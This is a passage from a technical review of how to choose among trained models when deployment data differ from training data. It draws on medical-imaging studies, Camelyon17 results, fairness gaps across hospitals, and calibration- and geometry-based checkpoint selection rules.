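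Scoring both runs on the same images helps, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, give the standard formula for the error of such a difference:

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)/n

Here s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two models' scores on individual images, and r is the correlation between those scores. They cite a median correlation of 0.67 for published comparisons of segmentation methods, which outline organs or tumours in scans. With that value, the standard error for 287 images falls from 3.0 to 1.7 points. At 85% accuracy, a correlation of 0.67 means that exactly one of the two runs is right on about 8% of the images. The remaining images don't help identify the better run.

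The table applies this to two runs with accuracies near 85%. The last two columns give the number of images needed for the better run to score higher 95% of the time.

| True difference | Chance that 287 shared images rank the runs correctly | Shared images needed | Images needed per run if not shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 61% | 9,100 | 27,600 |
| 1 point | 72% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2 points | 88% | 570 | 1,700 |
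| 3 points | 96% | 250 | 770 |

A difference half as large requires four times as many images. Measures that depend on only some of the patients, such as sensitivity, require even more. If 20% of the 287 images showed disease, a sensitivity of 85% would be calculated from 57 images and have a standard error of 4.7 percentage points.

A developer with ten runs needs to pick a good one, not rank them all correctly. On 287 shared images, each run's score has an independent error of about 1.2 points (1.7/√2). If σ is the standard deviation of the runs' true accuracies on the new camera, the correlation between measured and true accuracy is σ/√(σ² + 1.2²). With a σ of 1 point, choosing the run with the best score would gain about 1.0 points over a random pick, out of a possible 1.5. With a σ of 0.3 points, it would gain about 0.1 out of a possible 0.5. A few hundred images are therefore nearly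 useless for choosing among runs unless their true accuracies differ widely.

Comparing two training methods is harder than choosing between two trained models. Sanchez and colleagues add the seed variance of each method to the squared error above. If accuracy varies by 1 point between seeds for both methods, this contributes 1.4 points of error that more test images cannot reduce. In their simulations with that much variation, even a six-point lead on fewer than 300 cases had more than a 5% chance of favoring the worse method. A developer choosing between two finished models to deploy can leave out the seed term.

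### Few runs and older models

None of the four experiments tested whether choosing a run on shifted data works, so the gains above are only calculations. Testing it would require picking a run on some of the new camera's images, for example, and checking it on the rest. The spreads are also rough, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of about a quarter of its value.

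The imaging models were research pipelines from 2020 that D'Amour and Heller describe as precursors of medical applications. The team had validated them only on randomly held-out data, which is less validation than a developer of a regulated device would normally do.

The seed affects some newer models more than others. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports fine-tuning four pretrained chest X-ray models again with three new seeds each. The standard deviation of the AUC was at most 0.001 for two models, 0.006 for a third and 0.014 for the fourth, CheXWorld. CheXWorld's average AUC was 0.579, well below the 0.616 from its original seed. *MVC-Bench* (2026) found that calibration also varied much more across seeds for some medical models that combine images and text than for others.

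The effect of the seed can also depend on what the model has to find. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* (2026) compares two systems that outline brain tumours, using scans from an African dataset that neither had trained on. Changing the seed of one component made as much difference as changing the system for the tumour core, but far less difference than changing the system for the whole tumour.

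## Using a separate hospital to choose the model

The new camera in the retinal experiment supplied only 287 images, too few to rank runs of similar quality. A hospital can supply far more, so a developer with data from several hospitals can reserve one for choosing the model. For example, the developer could train on data from hospitals A, B and C, score every run and checkpoint on data from hospital D, and test the best one on data from hospital E. Unlike leave-one-domain-out validation, this method ranks finished models, so it could also distinguish between runs that differ only in their seeds.

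The arrangement assumes that D differs from A, B and C in ways that also matter at E. Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the new data have features that the training data lack, such as an unfamiliar tissue stain. In a correlation shift, the features are familiar but their relationship to the label changes, as when one hospital uses a portable X-ray machine only for its sickest patients and another uses it for everyone. D should therefore have an unfamiliar stain if E has one, and a misleading feature that loses its predictive value at E must lose some of it at D.

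The misleading feature does not have to lose all its predictive value at D. Suppose that a model relying on the feature is right 90% of the time at the training hospitals, while a model that ignores it is right 80% of the time everywhere. The second model will score higher on D's data as soon as the first one's accuracy there drops below 80%, even if the feature is still fairly reliable at D and completely misleading at E.

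### Tumour detection at five hospitals

Camelyon17 is a dataset of microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from breast-cancer patients, with ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The hospitals' slides differ mainly in their staining. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included the dataset in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts. They cut the slides into small patches and trained networks to predict whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour. Three hospitals supplied 302,436 patches for training, and a fourth supplied 34,904 for validation. The fifth supplied 85,054 for testing, and they chose it because its patches looked the most distinctive. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

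They also held out 33,560 patches from the training slides, so the two kinds of validation data can be compared. They tried nine combinations of settings, used the validation score to choose the combination and when to stop training, and averaged the results over ten seeds. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

| Data used for the choice | Accuracy at the training hospitals | Accuracy at the test hospital |
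|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |
| Fourth hospital | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |

Choosing the model with data from the fourth hospital improved performance at the fifth by 4.5 points. With ten seeds per row, the 95% interval for this gain runs from about −1 to 10 points, so the true gain could be zero. The same choice lowered performance at the training hospitals by 5.5 points, which matters to a developer who will also deploy the model there.

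The first row shows a clear tie, with runs that are almost indistinguishable at the training hospitals but vary widely at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues nevertheless suggest that WILDS may suffer less from underspecification than earlier work had found, because the average standard deviation between runs was 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on in-distribution (ID) data. Their figures come from models chosen on shifted data. For Camelyon17, choosing models this way raised the ID standard deviation from 0.1 to 5.2 points, so the comparison hides the tie.

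Validation data from the fourth hospital did not break the tie between seeds. Results at the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across seeds, so choosing the best of ten runs would gain about 9.9 points over choosing one at random. Koh and colleagues report that some models do well at every hospital, but that researchers cannot reliably identify them from the training and validation data. They therefore ask anyone who submits results on Camelyon17 to run ten seeds instead of the usual three.

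It was no better at choosing between training methods. Koh and colleagues tested ordinary training (ERM), IRM, CORAL and Group DRO, which minimizes the loss at the training hospital where it is highest.

| Method | Fourth hospital (validation) | Fifth hospital (test) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| Group DRO | 85.5 | 68.4 |
| IRM | 86.2 | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 86.2 | 59.5 |

The methods rank in the opposite order at the fifth hospital from the fourth. A developer who took the method with the best validation score would have used IRM or CORAL, which scored 6 and 11 points lower than ERM, respectively, at the test hospital. The validation scores are within 1.3 points of one another, which seed noise could explain, but the gap between ERM and CORAL at the test hospital is too large for that.

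The choice of validation data also mattered much less than the training recipe. Ye and colleagues also validated on the fourth hospital, but they started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and their ERM networks reached 94.7% at the test hospital. All but one of the 16 methods they compared scored between 93.5% and 95.5%. Koh and colleagues trained a different network, DenseNet-121, from scratch. They reserve the main Camelyon17 leaderboard for models without pretraining or colour augmentation because they want to test general methods, and they already knew that varying the stain colours in training can close much of the gap. The 24-point difference between the two studies cannot be attributed to pretraining alone, because several parts of the recipe changed at once. It is still more than five times the gain from choosing on the fourth hospital.

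On five other WILDS datasets, validating on shifted data gained 1.2 points for wildlife photographs and 0.9 for satellite images, but nothing for poverty maps, product reviews or computer code. Koh and colleagues contrast these results with DomainBed, where holding out whole domains did worse than pooled validation, and suggest that WILDS may differ because its datasets tend to have many more domains. That cannot explain the result for Camelyon17, which had the largest gain but has only five domains.

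### Intensive-care records and chest X-rays

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared the two selection rules for eight training methods, including ERM, IRM, VREx and CORAL. For each method, they trained networks with ten random combinations of settings, kept the network with the best validation AUC, and repeated the search five times.

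Their first task was to use the first 48 hours of intensive-care records to predict deaths in hospital. They trained on patients from American hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast and tested on patients from hospitals in the South. They validated on 1,846 patients from hospitals whose region is missing from the database. For chest X-rays, they trained on collections from Boston and Stanford, validated on one from Bethesda and tested on one from Spain.

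They then altered the data to create misleading correlations. In one version, they gave the network an extra feature that copied the patient's outcome but was wrong for some patients. At its strongest, the feature was right for 90% of patients on average in the training regions, 50% in the validation domain and 10% in the South. In another version, they removed patients so that the outcome depended on sex. In the Midwest, for example, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women died, compared with 10% and 50% in the South and 30% of both in the validation domain.

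The table gives the AUC at the test site for ERM and for the average of all eight methods, ERM included.

| Data | ERM, chosen on training domains | ERM, chosen on validation domain | Eight methods, chosen on training domains | Eight methods, chosen on validation domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, unaltered | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.862 |
| X-rays, eight findings | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.840 | 0.834 |
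| X-rays, pneumonia only | 0.718 | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.689 |
| Extra feature right for 90% in training | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.353 | 0.685 |
| Extra feature right for 70% in training | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.718 |
| Extra feature right for 50% in training | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.860 |
| Intensive care, outcome tied to sex | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.650 | 0.683 |
| Pneumonia, outcome tied to sex | 0.669 | 0.658 | 0.617 | 0.646 |

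In the last two rows, the network also received the patient's sex as an input.

On the unaltered data, choosing the model on the separate domain gave a lower AUC in 19 of the 24 method-task comparisons, by about 0.01 on average. Most of these differences are smaller than the standard deviation across the five repeats, though a few are larger, such as ERM's drop from 0.862 to 0.845 on the eight X-ray findings. The comparisons also share the same data, so they are only weak evidence that this selection rule does harm, but they give no evidence that it helps.

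Choosing the model on a separate domain probably had little to offer in the intensive-care task. Networks trained on the other regions did as well in the South as a network trained on Southern patients, which suggests that the South was not really shifted. The validation domain also contained only about 234 deaths, a small number for ranking runs. The X-ray shift was real, since a network trained on the Spanish images reached an AUC of 0.841 for pneumonia, compared with 0.718 for ERM. Choosing on the Bethesda images still did not help, perhaps because Bethesda and the Spanish hospital differ from Boston and Stanford in different ways.

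The separate domain has a large advantage when the extra feature is right for 90% of the training patients. Networks chosen on the training regions relied on the feature and did much worse than chance in the South, where it was usually wrong. Choosing on the validation domain raised ERM's AUC from 0.305 to 0.678. That is still far below the 0.871 ERM reached without the extra feature, because a selection rule can only pick from the networks that training produced. As the feature weakened, the advantage shrank to 0.003 for ERM and then disappeared.

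Zhang and colleagues expected the separate domain to do better on the altered data because they had given it a correlation partway between those of the training regions and the test region. They intended this to represent a developer who has limited information from a site closer to the place of deployment, but such a developer has to know which site that is. If the validation domain had contained the misleading feature at its training strength, it would have favoured the same bad networks as the training regions. The result therefore supports the rule only when the validation site is closer to the deployment site than the training sites are, and the unaltered X-rays show that a real hospital from outside the training set may not be.

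### Gaps between groups of patients

A developer may also care whether a model makes more mistakes for one group of patients than for another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this with 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the rate of the more harmful error. This rate is the share of patients with a disease whom the model misses or, for the label "no finding", the share of sick patients whom it declares healthy.

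Overall AUC in Boston predicted overall AUC elsewhere well, but the fairness gap in Boston did not reliably predict the gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues correlated the gap in Boston with the gap in outside data for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in five of the 16 cases and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

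One reason is that a new hospital can affect the groups differently. For two groups, the gap at a new hospital is

new gap = old gap + (rise in group 1's error rate − rise in group 2's error rate)

In one example, a network trained at Stanford misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at rates only 0.1 points apart. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 3.2 points. Stanford data alone would be enough to estimate the first term in the formula, but not the second.

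Yang and colleagues then compared eight selection criteria that use only data from the training hospital. They first discarded networks whose validation AUC was more than 5% below that of the best ERM network. They used each criterion to select one of the remaining networks and measured that network's fairness gap in outside data. They then calculated how much this gap exceeded that of an oracle choice, the network with the smallest gap in the outside data, and averaged the excess over 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and patient characteristic.

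Two selection criteria led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the training hospital. Both favour networks whose internal features contain little information about the patient's age, sex or race. Yang and colleagues measured this by freezing each network's features and training a simple classifier to predict the characteristic from them. One criterion selects the network with the lowest classifier accuracy, and the other selects the one with the lowest classifier AUC. This may work because a network that does not encode a characteristic cannot use it as a shortcut, however that characteristic relates to disease at the next hospital.

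It is less clear how much this improves fairness, because Yang and colleagues show the size of the improvement only in a chart. They emphasize a P value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the accuracy criterion against the smallest-gap criterion. A rank-sum test on two sets of 42 results cannot produce a value that small, even if every result in one set is better than every result in the other. The test probably compared the 1,000 resampled averages used for their confidence intervals, in which case the P value depends on how many resamples they drew. The direction of the result is plausible, but the P value does not measure how reliably the result would hold at other hospitals.

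The criterion can also have drawbacks. If sex directly affects the risk of a disease, a model that ignores it may be less accurate for everyone. Among networks predicting "no finding", those with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups, with a correlation of −0.85 for age. A developer could instead measure the fairness gap at a separate hospital used to choose the model, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether the gap at one outside hospital predicts the gap at another. The weak relationship between the gaps in Boston and those in the outside data is a reason for caution.

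### Recent studies across hospitals

*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) tests selection across institutions more directly, although it concerns choosing a statistical estimator rather than a diagnostic model. The estimators predict how often a model's reading of an X-ray will agree with the reference reading. For each receiving institution, a selector chose among seven options using only data from other institutions. Its predictions had an average Brier score, or mean squared error, of 0.1083 over 240 decisions. Using the same simple estimator every time gave 0.0853, and an oracle that always made the best choice gave 0.0799. Adapting the choice to each case could therefore have reduced the error only slightly, and the selector's poor choices increased it by much more.

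A model can also score poorly at an outside hospital for reasons that do not matter where it will be used. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) treats each of five hospitals in turn as the outside site and separates its patients by whether they resemble those at the development hospitals. For Hospital 4, the study concludes that the model was still suitable for the development hospitals, provided that a detector flagged very unusual patients, even though the conventional comparison had made it look unsuitable for deployment. At Hospital 5, a larger gap remained, which suggests that the model itself was less reliable than internal validation had indicated. A developer choosing among runs could similarly give more weight to the patients at hospital D who resemble those expected at E.

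The task also affects how much one hospital's score can be trusted. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) held out each of eight research centres in turn. One network predicted which patients would progress sooner, and it ordered 90% to 97% of comparable pairs correctly at every centre. A second network predicted the starting point of each patient's disease trajectory, and the variation it explained ranged from 3% to 62% across centres. A developer who validated the second network at a single centre could have judged it very poor or fairly good, depending on the centre.

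### Training on a hospital or validating on it

Data reserved for choosing a model cannot also be used to train it. In Camelyon17, the fourth hospital supplies a quarter of the development slides. In Zhang and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the Bethesda collection supplies 112,120 of about 553,000 development images. Because the Bethesda images come from a different source, adding them to the training data might improve the network more than adding the same number of extra images from Boston.

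There is some evidence that training on varied data helps a great deal. The 2025 systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell by up to 24% at outside hospitals, and that training on several centres improved performance there. Withholding a large centre from training can be especially harmful. In the Alzheimer's study, the largest centre had 41% of the patients, and the first network scored lowest when that centre was held out (0.904, against an average of 0.938), though its patients may also have been harder to predict.

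Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough comparison between having varied training data and using a separate domain to choose the model. They altered patients' recorded weight to make it a misleading signal of their outcome, and varied how much the signal's strength differed between training regions.

| Strength of the misleading signal | Similar training regions, chosen on them | More varied training regions, chosen on them | Similar training regions, chosen on validation domain |
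|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.388 | 0.556 | 0.446 |
| Strong | 0.209 | 0.244 | 0.492 |

The figures are ERM's AUC in the South. With a moderate signal, using more varied training regions helped about three times as much as choosing the model on a separate domain. With a strong signal, the separate domain helped much more, but it raised the average only to chance level, and results varied widely between repeats (standard deviation 0.181). Neither selection rule produced a usable model here, and the experiment did not test adding the validation domain to the training data.

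A developer can try to get both benefits by choosing the settings on hospital D and then retraining on all the hospitals, including D. This works for settings such as the learning rate if the best values do not change with the extra data. However, as with leave-one-domain-out validation, retraining discards the chosen seed or checkpoint. On Camelyon17, results at the fifth hospital varied so much between seeds that the retrained model could be considerably worse than the one the developer had picked.

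Using only one hospital to choose the model also favors models that happen to suit its stain, scanner or patients, so the winning score there overestimates performance elsewhere. On Camelyon17, ERM scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, and Koh and colleagues attribute part of this difference to stopping training at the best point for the fourth. A score from hospital E is therefore still necessary, and E must have no part in the choice. Using several hospitals to choose would reduce the influence of each one's peculiarities, but every additional hospital leaves less data for training. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing on the site, or combination of sites, closest to where the model will be used.

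A rule that uses several held-out domains can still give uneven results. Zaveri's rule made almost no difference on average for car interiors and wildlife photographs, but it gained 2.7 points at one camera location and lost 4.3 points in one car model. A developer who deploys in only one new place could therefore see a much larger gain or loss than the average.

Privacy law often prevents hospitals from sharing patient data, as Koh and colleagues note. This restricts training more than validation, because a hospital that cannot release its records could run the candidate models on its own computers and send back only their scores. The hospital would still need reliable labels, which are often scarce. Only 50 of the 1,000 slides in the full Camelyon17 collection have tumour annotations, and the benchmark uses those 50.

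If the hospital where the model will be used can label some of its own data, training on those data may be better than using another hospital to choose the model. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This 11.9-point gain was more than twice the gain from using ten slides from the fourth hospital for validation, although the standard deviation between seeds also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points. Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained only on data from the test site usually beat every method trained elsewhere. The exception was the unaltered intensive-care task, in which the local network reached an AUC of 0.852, while ERM trained on patients from the other three regions reached 0.879.

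## Choosing without data from the deployment setting

If no other hospital can supply labelled data, a developer still has held-out in-distribution (ID) data, the candidate networks and any shifted examples it can make or find. Developers can use these with several recent selection rules that consider more than ID accuracy. No such rule can work for every shift, and there is little evidence so far that any of them selects more accurate models than ordinary validation does.

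### A limit on every rule

The limit follows from a short proof in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. Suppose checkpoints A and B disagree on at least one input, such as a photograph that A classifies as a dog and B as a wolf. In one possible deployment setting, every example is this photograph with the label "dog", so A is always right and B is always wrong. In another, every example is the same photograph with the label "wolf", so B is always right and A is always wrong. The training-domain data and the saved checkpoints are identical in both settings, so a rule that uses nothing else must make the same choice in both, and that choice is wrong in one of them.

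Choosing at random does not solve this problem. A rule that picks A with probability p is right with probability p in the first setting and at most 1 − p in the second, so in at least one setting its probability of being right is at most one half. When the shift can be anything, no rule has a better worst case than tossing a fair coin between A and B.

The two settings in the proof are artificial, because the photograph cannot really show both animals, but a similar argument works with correct labels. If A and B each correctly label some photographs that the other gets wrong, then which run does better in deployment depends on which of these photographs are more common there. Tied runs usually differ in this way, as the disagreements between D'Amour and colleagues' ImageNet networks show.

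An assumption about the shift can make ID data useful again. Suppose that each checkpoint's accuracy in deployment is

deployment accuracy = ψ(ID accuracy) + ε

where ψ is an increasing function shared by all the checkpoints and ε is a remainder that differs from one checkpoint to another. The checkpoint with the higher ID accuracy is also better in deployment if its lead, after applying ψ, is larger than the biggest difference in ε between any two candidates. For example, let each point of ID accuracy be worth 0.8 points in deployment, and let ε differ by up to 4 points. An ID lead of more than 5 points then guarantees the right order, while a lead of half a point is worth only 0.4 points and could easily be reversed.

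When checkpoints are exactly tied, their ranking in deployment depends only on ε. To break the tie, a developer needs another measurement on the training domains that is related to ε. Researchers have tried measuring the calibration of the network's probabilities, the similarity of its features across training domains, and the geometry of those features.

### Choosing by calibration

With the coloured digits, a network that relies on colour cannot have the right confidence in both training domains, while one that relies on shape can. Good calibration in every training domain is therefore some evidence that a network does not depend on a feature whose reliability varies between domains.

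Wald, Feder and colleagues studied this connection in 2021 and proposed choosing, among models above a threshold for ID accuracy, the one with the lowest average calibration error in the training domains. In their experiments, they also recalibrated the models before comparing them. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* credits them with the principle and applies it to checkpoints from a single training run, without recalibration.

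The newer rule first finds the run's highest ID accuracy, averaged over the training domains, and keeps all checkpoints within 0.5 points of it. For each of these, it calculates the average validation loss and a class-by-class calibration error, which compares the probabilities for each class with how often that class is correct. It rescales each error so that the best remaining checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1, then picks the checkpoint whose larger rescaled error is smallest. Given three checkpoints with rescaled errors of (0, 1), (0.4, 0.3) and (1, 0), it would pick the second.

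The accuracy filter is essential because an untrained network can be almost perfectly calibrated. Office-Home has 65 classes, and an untrained network gives each of them a probability of about 1.5% and is right about 1.5% of the time. When the researchers dropped the filter and chose by class-wise calibration error alone, they selected the untrained network in 95.6% of the Office-Home runs, and average accuracy on the test domain was 1.9%. With a calibration error that considers only the top answer, the figures were 94.4% and 2.6%. Choosing by loss alone avoided this problem because the loss also penalizes vague predictions. It gave 60.4% accuracy, compared with 60.9% for choosing by ID accuracy.

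The researchers developed the rule on PACS, then tested it on 360 runs of five training methods on Office-Home and Terra Incognita. Calibration error here is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Rule | Test accuracy | Test calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | Best ID accuracy | 60.87 | 2.77 |
| | Accuracy filter, then reliability | 61.06 | 2.48 |
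| Terra Incognita | Best ID accuracy | 42.74 | 9.10 |
| | Accuracy filter, then reliability | 42.97 | 8.90 |

Calibration in the test domain improved on average, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero, but the gain was small. After taking square roots, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 16.6 to 15.7 points on Office-Home and from 30.2 to 29.8 on Terra Incognita. Accuracy changed by +0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so it may not have improved. Both intervals are probably somewhat too narrow because they ignore that many runs share seeds.

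The effect on a single run was much less predictable. In 264 of 540 runs (a total that includes those on PACS), the rule selected a different checkpoint than ID accuracy did. Switching to the rule's checkpoint lowered test accuracy in 118 of those 264 runs, or 45%, and in 76 it lowered it by at least a point.

Rank correlations among the checkpoints that passed the filter help explain this. The table averages these correlations over the runs with at least three such checkpoints. "Reliability" combines the two errors that the rule uses.

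| Dataset | ID accuracy with test accuracy | ID reliability with test reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| PACS | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The first column confirms that ID accuracy is nearly useless for ranking checkpoints within half a point of the best. Reliability on the training domains predicted reliability on the test domain reasonably well for Office-Home but poorly for the other two datasets.

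Other methods achieved more without any data from the test domain. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a single number, fitted on ID data, which changes its confidence but not its answers. In a separate comparison, the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy had a calibration error of 5.58. Temperature scaling lowered this to 5.00, while switching to the checkpoint picked by the new rule lowered it only to 5.48. With temperature scaling, the new rule's checkpoint had an error of 4.99, so a developer who already uses temperature scaling would gain very little from the rule.

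Averaging checkpoints, as SWAD does, improved accuracy more than the new rule did. In a new set of 180 Office-Home runs, averaging reached 62.6%, compared with 61.0% for the new rule and 60.9% for selecting by the best in-distribution accuracy. It required passing 500 batches of training images through the averaged network to recompute the statistics that some layers use to normalize their inputs. Without that step, accuracy fell to 48.4%.

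Leave-one-domain-out validation also chose better-calibrated checkpoints than the new rule in a comparison limited to ERM and VREx. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.8 points smaller, with no clear difference in accuracy, but the method required 216 extra training runs.

The filter's guarantee is looser than a tolerance of 0.5 points suggests, because validation accuracy is itself an estimate. Let T be the number of checkpoints, E the number of training domains, n_e the number of validation examples in domain e, and δ the tolerance. With probability at least 1 − α, the chosen checkpoint's true ID accuracy is within δ + 2r points of the best, where

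r = 100 · √( ln(2T/α) / (2E²) · Σ_e 1/n_e )

On Office-Home, with 51 checkpoints and about 780 validation images in each of three training domains, r is about 4 points at 95% confidence, so the guaranteed margin is 8.6 points. The actual loss is probably much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case.

A tight filter also prevents the rule from resolving a conflict between accuracy and calibration. On the coloured digits, it would remove the networks that use shape before comparing calibration, because their ID accuracy is about ten points lower. Accuracy-filtered calibration is therefore a way to choose among networks with similar ID accuracy, and a developer who suspects a misleading feature would have to accept a much larger tolerance.

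### Comparing features across the training domains

An earlier rule also measures how much a network's internal features differ between domains. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, prove that for a fixed final classifier, requiring a lower classification loss can never reduce the smallest achievable difference between the features of the familiar and unfamiliar domains, and may increase it. Choosing the model with the lowest validation loss could therefore favour features that change more in a new domain.

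Their rule minimizes

0.8 · classification loss + 0.2 · feature difference

over the candidates between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss. Since the new domain is unavailable, they measure the feature difference between the training domains. This assumes that features that are stable across those domains will also be stable in the next one.

Lyu and colleagues compared this with ordinary training-domain validation for 12 training methods. Averaged over the methods, accuracy fell by 0.4 points on PACS and rose by 0.5 on VLCS. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, average accuracy rose from 10.2% to 11.4%. The best single result there was 15.6%, for VREx, which is far below both chance and the 55.2% that VREx reached in DomainBed with oracle selection.

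The failure on coloured digits occurs because about half the digits are red in each training domain, so a feature that records only colour has the same distribution in both. The domains differ in how often red goes with label 1, which a comparison of feature distributions alone does not detect.

### The geometry of a network's features

Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, use the way a network arranges ID images internally. For each image, the last hidden layer produces a list of numbers called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in space. Hazratian and colleagues take 100 validation images from each class and link two images of the same class if each is among the other's ten nearest neighbours. This gives one graph per class for every checkpoint, from which they calculate three quantities:

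- Global complexity is the sum of the logarithms of the positive eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes its links. It depends on how many ways there are to connect all the images without forming a loop. Lower values are supposed to indicate a more coherent class.
- Curvature compares the distance between two linked images with the distance between their neighbourhoods. It is positive when the neighbourhoods are closer together than the images themselves, which is supposed to indicate regular local structure.
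- The topological defect summarizes loops and disconnected fragments in the graph.

The final score is a weighted sum of these quantities and two terms that measure disagreement between the first two quantities. The developer deploys the checkpoint with the lowest score.

Fitting the weights requires no shifted data. Hazratian and colleagues alter the embeddings in ways that should be harmless, such as rotating them or adding slight noise, and in ways that destroy their structure, such as shuffling the labels. They fit the weights so that the harmless changes barely affect the score and the destructive ones raise it. The method assumes that a network that arranges familiar images coherently will also perform better on unfamiliar ones.

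The main experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 21 checkpoints saved during the run. These were tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs, and on CIFAR-10-C, which adds corruptions at five strengths. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Chosen by TopoGeoScore | Best of the 21 checkpoints | Chosen by curvature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 89.75 | 89.75 | 71.25 |
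| Corruption strength 1 | 92.54 | 92.54 | 78.43 |
| Corruption strength 2 | 88.44 | 88.45 | 70.80 |
| Corruption strength 3 | 83.95 | 84.08 | 65.91 |
| Corruption strength 4 | 79.97 | 80.18 | 59.81 |
| Corruption strength 5 | 70.55 | 70.97 | 48.63 |

The chosen checkpoint was at most 0.42 points below the best one. However, the score uses no test images, so it selects the same checkpoint for every test set, and all six rows are results for that one checkpoint. Choosing by global complexity alone gave the same accuracy in every row, so the other parts of the score made no difference here.

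Hazratian and colleagues compare their score with other geometric scores and with the oracle, but they do not report the accuracy of the checkpoint that ordinary ID validation would have chosen, so the experiment does not show that their method improves on ordinary validation. In a single run on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary photographs and on similar or mildly corrupted ones tends to rise together, so the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy might have done just as well.

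Another of their results looks stronger than it is. They pool all five corruption strengths and report that the selected checkpoint's accuracy drops from 92.536% to 70.546% when they no longer require the score to stay the same under harmless changes. The usual checkpoint's accuracy at the highest strength is also exactly 70.546%, so the 22-point drop probably comes from comparing different corruption strengths, not from choosing a worse checkpoint.

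The correlations between the score and test accuracy are also hard to interpret, because any quantity that rises or falls steadily during training will correlate with an accuracy that rises during training. On CIFAR-10.1 the rank correlation was −0.945, which is in the desired direction. Hazratian and colleagues discuss this problem in a second experiment, in which networks classify scientific papers by subject and the test papers come from later years. After they controlled for the training epoch and ID accuracy, one topological measure's rank correlation with test accuracy fell from 0.96 to −0.29, and another's fell from 0.94 to 0.37. They do not report the same control for the CIFAR-10.1 result.

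Comparisons between separately trained models avoid the problem of training progress, but each includes only five models. For five ImageNet networks, global complexity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on corrupted photographs and 0.90 with accuracy on ordinary ones, so it may add little information beyond ID accuracy. For five language models tested on HANS, the geometric measures were strongly related to the gap between ID and HANS accuracy but less consistently related to HANS accuracy.

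### Small gaps and collapsed networks

A measure that predicts the gap between training loss and deployment loss does not necessarily identify the best model. Nagarsekar and colleagues point out that deployment loss is the training loss plus this gap. A network with a training loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.5 has a deployment loss of 0.6. Another with a training loss of 0.6 and a gap of 0.2 has a deployment loss of 0.8, so it is worse despite its smaller gap.

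The researchers tested geometric scores on molecule, protein and drug-response tasks, where ordinary validation sometimes fails. They repeated each task 20 or 30 times, with a new pool of 48 candidates each time. Rank transfer, the rank correlation between validation and deployment losses, was fairly high for molecules, low for drug response and close to zero for the two protein tasks. The researchers expected the geometric scores to help more where rank transfer was lower.

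Nagarsekar and colleagues tested two main scores. The activity score is the average squared output of the network's hidden units on training examples. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures how steeply the training loss curves upwards when the weights change. Lower is supposed to be better for both. The table gives the median squared error in deployment after they removed networks in which most units were inactive.

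| Task | Validation loss | Activity | Sharpness | Random pick | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell permeability of molecules | 0.475 | 0.477 | 0.502 | 0.519 | 0.445 |
| Fat solubility of molecules | 0.495 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.535 | 0.477 |
| Response to new drugs | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.667 |
| Amylase proteins | 2.58 | 2.12 | 2.38 | 2.51 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic-core proteins | 22.92 | 22.81 | 25.33 | 23.05 | 20.58 |

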